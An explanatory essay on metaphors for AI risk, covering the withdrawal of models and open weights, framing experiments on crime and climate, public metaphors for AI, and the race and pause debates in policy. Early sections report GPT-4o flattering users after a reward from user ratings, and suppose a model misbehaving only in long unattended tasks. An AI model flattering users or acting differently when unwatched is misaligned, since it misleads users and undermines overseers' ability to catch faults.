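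Some of the danger from published weights falls over time, because the weights stay the same while software companies fix the flaws that the model could help someone exploit. A model that was dangerous to hospital computers in its first month may be much less so after a year. But this doesn't help against a weapon that has no defence, and users can still add better tools or further training to an old model.

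### Models that companies can call back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in an afternoon. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after it finished releasing the update. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just as quickly in June 2026, on the US government's orders.

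The GPT-4o case is also a good example of a wish gone wrong. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal holding flattery in check. The company had in effect wished for answers that people like, and the model gave them. The first three premises of the wish story hold reasonably well, but the fourth fails because OpenAI could still withdraw the update. This is a strong reason to keep the literal wish and the open bottle apart as metaphors, since a badly worded wish does much less damage when the wisher can cancel it within days.

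Withdrawal has limits. It can't undo a decision that someone made on the model's advice, and it can't retrieve answers that a competitor has already used to train a model of its own. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Flattery is easy to notice, because millions of people see it at once. A model that behaved badly only during long, unattended tasks might stay in use for months. And the company has to be willing: a developer with paying customers may hesitate over a fault that it would have fixed before release. (Companies also keep some models from the public altogether, which leaves their own staff as the only users.)

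### Methods and habits

Published methods are harder to withdraw than model weights because readers can remember them. Google couldn't have withdrawn the 2017 design behind modern language models once other laboratories had understood it. But using a method takes more than knowing it. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and put its nuclear material under international inspection, though its physicists still knew how the bombs worked. The equivalent for AI would be controls on advanced chips, which work only as long as training a powerful model takes a lot of them. If methods become efficient enough, people will need fewer chips to turn a published idea into a finished model.

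Habits are at the other end. Nothing physical prevents people from giving up an AI system they rely on, but they may refuse to. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It could have held out, as companies often do when they retire a product. A hospital or power company would find it harder to give up an AI system, because it may have dismissed the people who knew how to work without it. It can stay able to do so by keeping some of those staff and practising with the AI switched off, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. This costs money every year, but an organisation that doesn't do it is choosing to become permanently dependent on the system.

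### Opening it on purpose

Supporters of open weights see irreversibility as one of their advantages. A company that builds its business on a hosted model can lose access to it overnight, as happened to foreign customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Nobody can take away a model that runs on the customer's own machines. A hospital can use one without sending patients' records to another company, and a small country can adapt one to its own language. If only a few companies hold the best models, they and their governments have power over everyone else, which may be a greater danger than misuse by outsiders.

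Open weights also let more people look for faults. Järviniemi and colleagues needed access to the models' full written reasoning, which developers don't normally give to the public. With an open model, any university could run that kind of replay and also examine the model's internal workings.

Supporters add that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, hosted models and older open models. This is the right comparison, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used it in July 2024 when it recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. That recommendation may be out of date, because the models of 2024 could not do what Mythos 5 did. The method can also understate risk when developers apply it one release at a time,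 since ten releases together may add a great deal of risk even if each adds little to the last.

A developer can postpone the choice. Suppose publishing a model brings a benefit B each year if the model is harmless, and costs H in total if it turns out to be dangerous, which has probability q. Waiting a year to find out which it is gives up one year's benefit and avoids the harm. It is worth doing when

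qH > (1 − q)B

If the harm would be 20 times the yearly benefit, the developer should wait whenever q is above about 5%. If a year of testing would reveal the danger only half the time, the threshold rises to about 9%. The threshold falls if the developer offers the model from its own computers in the meantime, because users then get much of the benefit without the risk of permanent copies.

The calculation assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model during the year. Kapoor and Narayanan say that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that waits may gain a few months rather than a year.

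## Do metaphors change what people want done?

Thinking of AI development as a car without a steering wheel gives people a reason to want rules about what companies build, and thinking of it as Russian roulette gives them a reason to want a ban. But hearing a metaphor may not change what people want. Psychologists have tested this in experiments, mostly on crime and climate change.

### A beast or a virus

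Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or jails, and reform, such as better schools. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% wanted enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

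This matches what people say about real beasts and viruses. The researchers asked 28 other people to imagine a real beast or a real virus threatening a city and to say how to deal with it. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find the source and stop the spread. Yet when asked which part of the report had influenced them most, most of the students cited the statistics and only 3% cited the metaphor.

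Four more experiments, all online, helped to explain the result. Changing only whether the report called crime a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city still produced a gap of 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" first and then read a report without the metaphor. The metaphor also affected which of four topics people chose to investigate. Of those who read about a beast, 40% chose the police or prisons over schools or the economy, compared with 22% of those who read about a virus. The metaphor had no such effect when it came in the last sentence of the report. The researchers concluded that metaphors shape how people interpret the facts that follow. If so, it matters which description of AI people encounter first.

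None of these experiments included a group that read the same report with a plain word in place of the metaphor. The 18-point gap among the students could therefore mean that the beast metaphor made people harsher, that the virus metaphor made them milder, or both.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added the missing group, who read that crime was a "problem". They built on a second study by the same pair, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which people chose from a list of measures instead of writing their own. Three of the four new experiments, one of them in Dutch, had just over 250 participants each, and the last had 1,026. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them. Two of the experiments also asked people for their preferences before they read anything. Reading about crime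 moved people towards enforcement whichever word the report used. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States.

### Counting the neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), who ran the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that much of the disagreement came from one item on the list, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. People in 2011 had rated it 59 on average, on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but a new group in 2014 rated it 37. The researchers suggested that news about race and policing might have changed how Americans saw such programmes, although only 35 people had rated the item in 2011.

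Moving this one item from enforcement to reform reversed the result. Before the change, among people who read the original text in the largest of the Dutch team's experiments, 58% of the virus group and 52% of the beast group put an enforcement measure first, the opposite of what the theory predicts. After the change, the beast group was about five percentage points more likely than the virus group to put enforcement first.

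Reclassifying answers after seeing the results is risky, because researchers can keep regrouping them until they get the result they expected. These researchers had some independent grounds for doing it, since they had already left the item out of some experiments in 2013 for being less clear-cut than the others. They also ran a new experiment without it, asking 521 people to choose between more street patrols and a combination of education reform and after-school programmes. Among those who read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about a virus.

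That gap of 7.6 points is less than half the original one, and it is imprecise. With about 260 people in each group, its standard error is

√(0.610 × 0.390/260 + 0.534 × 0.466/260) ≈ 0.043

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 16 points. The researchers used a different test, which asked whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor, and got a result just inside the usual limit for statistical significance (p = 0.039).

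In 2011 they wrote that a single metaphor could influence people's opinions more than being a Democrat or a Republican. But in the 2015 experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between readers of different metaphors.

### How large is the average effect?

A meta-analysis by Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined the results of 91 studies with 34,783 participants. On average, metaphors moved people 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d) in the expected direction compared with plain language.

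They also separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. An article that says politicians "battle" over a budget uses a word from war, while an article about who is ahead in the polls uses the concept of a race, even if the word "race" never appears. The last column of the table converts each average into the share of people reading metaphors who would support a policy that half of those reading plain language would support, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve.

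| | Studies | Average effect (d) | Support rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words | 55 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 59% |
| All | 91 | 0.11 | 54% |

On these figures, calling AI development a "race" once would have very little effect, while organising a whole article around whether America or China is ahead might have more. But such an article also gives readers different information, so some of the larger effect may come from the facts the writer chose rather than the metaphor.

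The average may be somewhat too high. Brugman and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. Effects averaged 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance. But another check suggested that only one study was missing.

The meta-analysis includes all four of the Dutch team's experiments but leaves out the 2011 experiments because they had no version without a metaphor. This partly explains why people disagree about the size of the effect. If the beast and virus metaphors shift opinion in opposite directions, the difference between the two groups' responses will be larger than the effect of either metaphor alone.

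Sample size is another reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, an experiment needs about

15.7/d²

people in each. That is roughly 1,300 per group for an effect of 0.11 and 9,800 for an effect of 0.04. If "beast" and "virus" each moved opinion by 0.04 in opposite directions, the gap between them would be 0.08, and detecting it would take about 2,450 people per group. Steen and colleagues had about 340 for each wording in their largest experiment. Their results are good evidence against a gap of 18 points, but they can't rule out one of two or three.

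Metaphors had more effect on beliefs, such as how threatening something is (0.29), than on attitudes, such as which policy people prefer (0.10). They had no reliable effect on what people intended to do. A reader could therefore come to believe that AI development has no means of slowing down without changing their mind about whether to pause it.

These averages may not apply to the metaphors in the AI debate. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars analyse in real political language are typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments. A gun at a child's head, for example, is more extreme than "crime is a beast". The Dutch team also suggested that a metaphor may matter only when people need it to understand the subject. Most people understand crime, but fewer understand how companies train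 AI models. Both points suggest larger effects for AI. But people following the AI debate hear many competing metaphors, while people in these experiments usually read one and answered questions straight afterwards.

### War, race and cliff edge

The closest experimental test of a race metaphor is about climate change. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) had people read a short article that described American efforts to cut emissions as a war, a race or an issue. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, the sample was 3,000 Americans, and the wording varied so that, for example, the country would "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and "go after" it in the race version.

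People who read the war version saw more urgency and risk than those who read the race version, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. People who read the plain version tended to fall in between. The race metaphor didn't make the problem seem more urgent than plain language did, and may have made it seem slightly less so. Putting the emissions targets in the near or the distant future made no difference.

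This is weak evidence about arms-race metaphors, because in the climate article everyone is racing against a problem, and nobody loses if another country cuts its emissions first. In an arms race the opponent is another country, and the phrase also evokes war. *War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018), a later review of war metaphors by the same team, concluded that their effects depend so much on context that blanket judgements about them are misguided. A metaphor can also frighten people without persuading them. In an experiment described in Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America*, war metaphors made Republicans especially anxious, while Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes to climate change.

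*Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) also tested metaphors for climate change, comparing a "cliff edge" with a "minefield" and a plain "issue". The researchers chose the minefield because it can represent a danger that grows with every step, while a cliff has one edge. Some versions of the text also emphasised what people were doing. One headline read "Climate change is a cliff edge – and we are driving the earth towards it", which combines the driving and cliff metaphors used for AI risk.

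The researchers recruited 1,542 Americans who believed in climate change, and 1,201 of them passed the checks. Surprisingly for images of disaster, both metaphors made people more likely to think that the United States could avoid the worst outcome, but only when the text also described people as able to act. Neither metaphor changed how much people thought their own actions could help. The experiment couldn't show much about urgency, because 96% of participants already considered climate change urgent. It also left out climate sceptics, whom a warning would most need to persuade.

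### An arms race in every version

For AI itself, the nearest thing to a test is a survey experiment from 2018, several years before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

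- A senior national security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking called for using AI for the good of all people, in an article that gave the same warning about war.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

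Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed people's answers, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The warning about war can't fully explain the drop, because the Hawking article contained it too. The speaker, the exact wording or chance may have made the difference.

Every group read the words "arms race", even the people who saw no article, so the experiment can't show the metaphor's effect. But it shows that people who have just read about an arms race can still be persuaded to want less military investment. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between their answers was only −0.05. People who favoured more investment were therefore hardly less likely than others to favour cooperation, although the arms race metaphor suggests that a country has to choose between the two.

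Polls from 2026 also suggest that people can accept that there is an AI race without concluding that winning it matters more than regulation. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* likewise describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's talk of a race. Yet *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. These polls measured opinion at one moment and can't show how much the word "race" influenced it. Measuring that would require randomly assigning people to read different wording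 before they answer the same question.

No published experiment appears to have done this for AI with the driving, Russian roulette, cliff or genie metaphors, or to have measured whether any of them changes support for regulation or a pause. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. One group could read that AI development is a car without brakes, another that it is a car without a steering wheel, and a third could read the same facts without a metaphor. If the effects are as small as the average in the meta-analysis, the experiment would need about 3,900 people, about one and a half times as many as the April poll.

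### What Americans compare AI to

People also come up with their own metaphors. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked almost 13,000 Americans to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They kept about 11,800 answers after removing those that looked as though ChatGPT had written them and others that were unusable.

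The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. Software then sorted about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. They then added the leftover answers that were close enough to one of the 20 clusters, which left about 1,160 answers outside any cluster.

The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). The "genie" group, which also includes wizards and fortune-tellers, came ninth with 498 answers (4%). One person chose a genie because it "can create positive and negative things", and another compared AI to a fortune-teller who answers questions. Neither answer involves a wish that goes wrong because of its wording. Another 2% compared AI to an animal. Some described training a dog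 and one mentioned a "tame wolf", so specialists aren't the only people who disagree about whether AI is more like a chimpanzee or a golden retriever.

Cars, arms races, revolvers and cliffs are not among the 20 groups. This doesn't mean the public rejects them, because the question was about how AI works, not about the people building it.

The participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Cheng and colleagues scored every metaphor for how warm, competent and human it made AI seem. They measured how human it seemed by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34% over the period, and average warmth rose by 41%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who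 called it a thief tended to be less trusting and less willing. Together, the metaphors and their scores predicted 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI.

These results don't show that the metaphors affected people's trust in AI. A person who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators, for example, has a reason both to distrust AI and to choose that word. The researchers accounted for age, gender, ethnicity and how often people used AI, but they couldn't account for everything that might affect both trust and the choice of metaphor. Also, only 57 people compared AI to a thief. To find the effect of the word, someone would have to randomly give some people "thief" and others "teacher", then measure trust in both groups.

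Trust is also different from a view about policy. Someone who trusts a chatbot enough to use it every day may still want the government to license the company that makes it.

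## How the metaphors entered policy debates

Metaphors can affect policy even if they change few voters' minds, because the people who write and apply laws use them too. A judge who decides that a chatbot is like a search engine has gone a long way towards deciding who is liable for its errors. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can have this kind of influence:

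1. Engineers and investors decide what to build. By one account, describing electric cars as a "computer on wheels" kept engineers interested in the early 2000s, after General Motors had cancelled its EV1.
2. Scholars decide what to study. Comparing software code to legal text encouraged lawyers to examine what code does to people, and not only how it works.
3. Governments decide which problems to take up. Vivid descriptions of injuries helped campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines, but have done less for the campaign against "killer robots".
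4. Officials decide which rules to consider. If AI is a "product", product safety law seems to fit, although it may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.
5. Legislators and judges fit the technology into the law. People suing the makers of image generators call the software a collage tool, which suggests copying. Others compare it to an inspector who measures pictures, which suggests that it copies nothing.

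A metaphor's influence is easiest to see in court decisions, because judges usually have to give reasons. Investors and ministers often don't, so claims about how metaphors influence their decisions rely more on inference.

Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI, among them a brain, an alien, a slave, "autocomplete on steroids" and the new electricity. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. He also noted what each would lead a policymaker to worry about. People who call AI a "black box", for example, worry that nobody can explain its decisions, but may overlook the human choices that went into it. He didn't measure how often officials use each analogy, so the survey doesn't show how much influence each one has.

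Maas's list of metaphors mostly describes AI itself rather than the situation of the people building it, and it doesn't include cars, revolvers or cliffs. It does include "frontier", as in "frontier model", which Maas thinks suggests danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild place with little oversight. AI companies and members of Congress now use the word as if it were a technical term.

Comparisons with institutions can be just as loaded. The Rockefeller Foundation points out that "an FDA for AI" implies a government agency that inspects and approves AI applications, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. "An MPAA for AI" implies that companies regulate themselves, as Hollywood studios do with film ratings.

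### The internet as a battlefield

For over a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, he claims that the word helped to justify both. Another metaphor, "information superhighway", suggested publicly funded infrastructure under federal regulation, which would have made a civilian agency the more natural choice.

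But the military also had a practical reason to act. In 2008 malicious software spread through its classified networks, and William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later called the incident a turning point. Those networks would have needed protection whatever people called them, so the metaphor better explains why the response took the form of a military command than why there was a response at all.

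### "Winning the Race"

Fears of losing an AI race took hold in Washington in 2017, after China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The publication Transformer has traced the demands Americans based on those fears. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

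People used the same metaphor to argue for lighter regulation of AI products, more public spending and heavier regulation of trade. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million news items published between 2012 and 2020 to find out how common such language was. They counted four ways of writing about AI: as a competition, as killer robots, as the end of work and as an economic gold rush. Competition came up 1,702 times, more than twice as often as any other. But it appeared in only 1.3% of the articles that mentioned AI in 2020, and its share of AI coverage had peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan.

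These figures are probably too low. The software looked for terms such as "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it missed anything phrased differently. When the researchers checked 250 articles by hand, they found six that the search should have caught. If that sample is typical, the search found 3,207 articles and missed about 2,900. The count includes rivalry between companies. About 30% of the competition items came from three press release services, so much of the language came from organisations promoting themselves, not from journalists.

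Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, collected a later sample of 300,000 words about AI from the EU, Britain and the United States. It also covers political leaders and officials, and race, journey, war and building metaphors dominated. Stone thinks industry speakers choose their metaphors deliberately, while advocates of safer AI do not. For example, someone who uses the driving metaphor to warn about missing brakes has already accepted that everyone is on a journey.

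By July 2025 the race was official policy. "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence," begins the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, whose full title starts with "Winning the Race". Asia Times counted more than 90 recommended federal actions. Three days later China released its own plan at a conference in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good" and says people can realise its potential only through "global solidarity". The two governments chose nearly opposite metaphors and made many of the same proposals:

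| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Encourage open-source and open-weight AI | Build open-source communities across borders |
| Infrastructure | Faster permits and a larger power grid | Faster construction of clean power and data centres |
| Government | Speed up adoption, including by the military | Make public bodies "pacesetters" in using AI |
| Safety | Research on how models work and how to evaluate them | Risk testing, research on how models work, and emergency response |
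| Other countries | Export American AI, tighten chip controls, counter Chinese influence | Work through the UN, help poorer countries, remove "technology barriers" |

Only the last row follows the metaphors closely. In that row, each government's metaphor also suits its position. The United States controls access to the best chips, while China is subject to those controls and would gain if the barriers were removed. China's plan doesn't discuss military AI. Neither government proposed slowing AI development.

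The American plan did discourage some policy options. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and to give less where those rules might make the money less effective, though it leaves states free to pass "prudent" laws. It also directs officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk. The plan's support for open weights fits the race metaphor poorly, because Chinese developers can download American models too. The White House reasoned that open models could become global standards, which is an argument about market share rather than finishing first.

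President Trump used the race metaphor at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), he said the United States was leading China "by a lot". *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports his view that whoever masters the technology first wins. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use part of a large lead for safety, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), said the Justice Department would monitor it instead.

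The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked that same day for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Leaders of more than 20 countries had also called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Two months earlier, China had issued another plan for international cooperation, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes as a way to bridge a "global intelligence divide". So China's cooperative language was no more useful than America's competitive language for predicting whether the country would accept binding limits.

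### Pressing pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't stop.

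Most people know "pause" as a button on a video player. Applied to AI, it has these premises:

1. There is one machine.
2. Somebody can reach the button.
3. Nothing changes while the film is paused.
4. Whoever paused the film will start it again from the same place.

The first three premises fail, as does the idea of one car with one brake, because there were several laboratories, and chipmakers and rivals could have kept working. The fourth caused the most trouble because a pause has to end. The signatories set a minimum length but didn't say who would decide that training could resume or what evidence that person would need.

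Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Schmidt opposed a six-month pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wrote in TIME that developers should "shut it all down". Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues objected that the letter distracted people from the harm existing systems were doing, which a halt to training larger ones wouldn't reduce.

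No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July. In October Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. The letter may have encouraged both the order and the summit, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

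Campaigners later chose words that didn't imply a restart. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which governments should not lift until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. The statement included the conditions that had been missing, but it didn't specify who would decide whether they had been met.

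By 2026 company leaders preferred "pacing". The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) quotes a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Under pacing, development never stops, so nobody has to decide when to resume it, but somebody still has to set the pace. In motor racing, a safety car sets the pace after an accident. All the cars must slow down and may not overtake, but those behind can close up on the leader. Losing ground in this way is one reason a company or country with a lead might resist pacing.

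The Internet Governance Project calls the policy incoherent, because global pacing needs China's cooperation while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. The two aims are in tension, but governments have combined similar aims before. The United States negotiated nuclear arms limits with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

The AI moratorium that came closest to becoming American law was a 2025 proposal by Republicans in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed the measure, but IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The third premise of the pause metaphor would have failed here too, because AI would have kept changing while state laws stayed the same.

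### A legal limit on the odds

If AI development is like Russian roulette, an obvious question for legislators is how low the risk of catastrophe must be before anyone may proceed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not estimate that risk. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, urged companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligence before they built one.

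His model was Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, who considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Retellings put the risk Compton would accept at either three in a million or one in three million, both far below the estimates people give for AI.

Some laws set such limits for other dangers. In the Netherlands, a hazardous plant may not expose people living nearby to more than a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. A comparable limit for AI would require developers to show that the risk was low enough before going ahead. It would draw attention away from AI's possible benefits, which the roulette metaphor leaves out, and from any harm short of catastrophe.

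It would also be very hard to apply. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk from AI over a century is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of

1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.00105

or about one in 950, roughly 1,000 times the Dutch limit. The lowest answer in the survey that titotal cites, one in 100 billion over five years, is about 500,000 times below the limit. A regulator who used Ord's figure would have to ban the technology, and one who used the other would have nothing to do. For a chemical plant, inspectors can narrow the range with records of leaks and fires at similar plants. For superintelligence, a legal limit would mostly move the argument from the acceptable risk to the choice of estimator. The Dutch limit also concerns the death of one person, and a limit for extinction ought presumably to be much stricter.

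No country appears to have written a maximum probability of AI catastrophe into law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the risk that remains in "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to be "acceptable", but gives no figure. In Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and they have mostly described dangerous abilities instead of probabilities. The EU also places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials can check a quantity of computing far more easily than the odds of extinction. These rules and commitments therefore seem closer to the cliff metaphor, in which markers warn of a dangerous edge, than to roulette, which would suggest a limit on the probability of disaster.

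### Cause or symptom?

Metaphors may have led officials to these decisions, or officials may have picked metaphors to suit decisions they had already made. CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study by the team that counted news articles, allows for both. It assumes that opinion makers use language to influence others and justify new policies, and that the same language is a "barometer" of what people already think.

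Biden's officials cited the race with China to justify restricting chip sales there, and Trump's officials cited the same race to justify relaxing the restrictions. Companies also used the metaphor to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic argued that beating China required export controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Since the metaphor was used to support both sides, it can't have determined chip policy. It may still have narrowed the choice, as neither administration made a joint slowdown with China its policy.

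Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, who accepts that the competition is real but says people use the arms race story to "unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows that this doesn't always work against strong opposition, since senators could believe in the race and still protect their states' power to regulate.

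Private records would be better evidence, because an official who uses a metaphor only in public may be using it to win support for a decision. Historians have such records for the Vietnam War. In 1965, President Johnson's advisers argued about whether Vietnam was more like Munich, where Britain and France had appeased Hitler, or more like Korea. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied their papers for his book *Analogies at War* (1992) and found that they used these comparisons in private too. He argued that the comparison with Korea in particular helped explain why Johnson escalated gradually. An American advance in Korea had brought China into the war, and Johnson's advisers feared that this would happen again. This is good evidence that an analogy can affect which option leaders choose, though even private memos can contain rationalisations.

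There is little public evidence of whether people who describe AI as a race believe it is one, and that evidence is mixed. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, which suggests that the officials believed in the race. It also describes a 2017 meeting at which Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

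Researchers could learn more by giving briefings that differ only in their metaphors to legislators' staff, then comparing the advice the staff write. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with AI metaphors. Experiments on the public have found small average effects on policy preferences, but they can't show how a metaphor affects a committee that has lobbyists, lawyers and months to think.

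The two explanations are also compatible, because an official who chooses a metaphor to sell a decision expects it to persuade someone. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If she is even partly right, the race metaphor affects which proposals succeed, even if it doesn't affect what people propose.

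On the evidence so far, interests matter more than how vivid a metaphor is. Technology companies, defence contractors and much of the government backed the race metaphor, and many of the policies they wanted were adopted. "Pause" and Russian roulette were at least as vivid and received worldwide attention, but the laboratories that would have had to stop opposed it, and no government adopted a pause or a limit on the odds of catastrophe. Three cases are too few to prove this, particularly because stopping AI development is a much larger request than issuing building permits faster.

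### Would plain words help?

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that fear of rogue machines and excitement about AI rest on the same "broken metaphors", which describe software as if it had a human mind. The habit goes back to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a proposed summer workshop, largely to set it apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Shortly before Sinha wrote, Trump told the UN that his government would now say "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and disrupts lawmaking, and wants regulators to get rid of it.

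Sinha's main example is "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a language model. The word implies that the model normally perceives the truth and has briefly stopped doing so. Sinha says the model predicts likely text by the same operation whether the statement is true or false. This correction is useful to a court because it makes false output a predictable feature of the product rather than a freak event. But Sinha goes too far in adding that a language model has no concept of truth or falsehood. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that large models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct, which would be difficult if they did not represent the difference.

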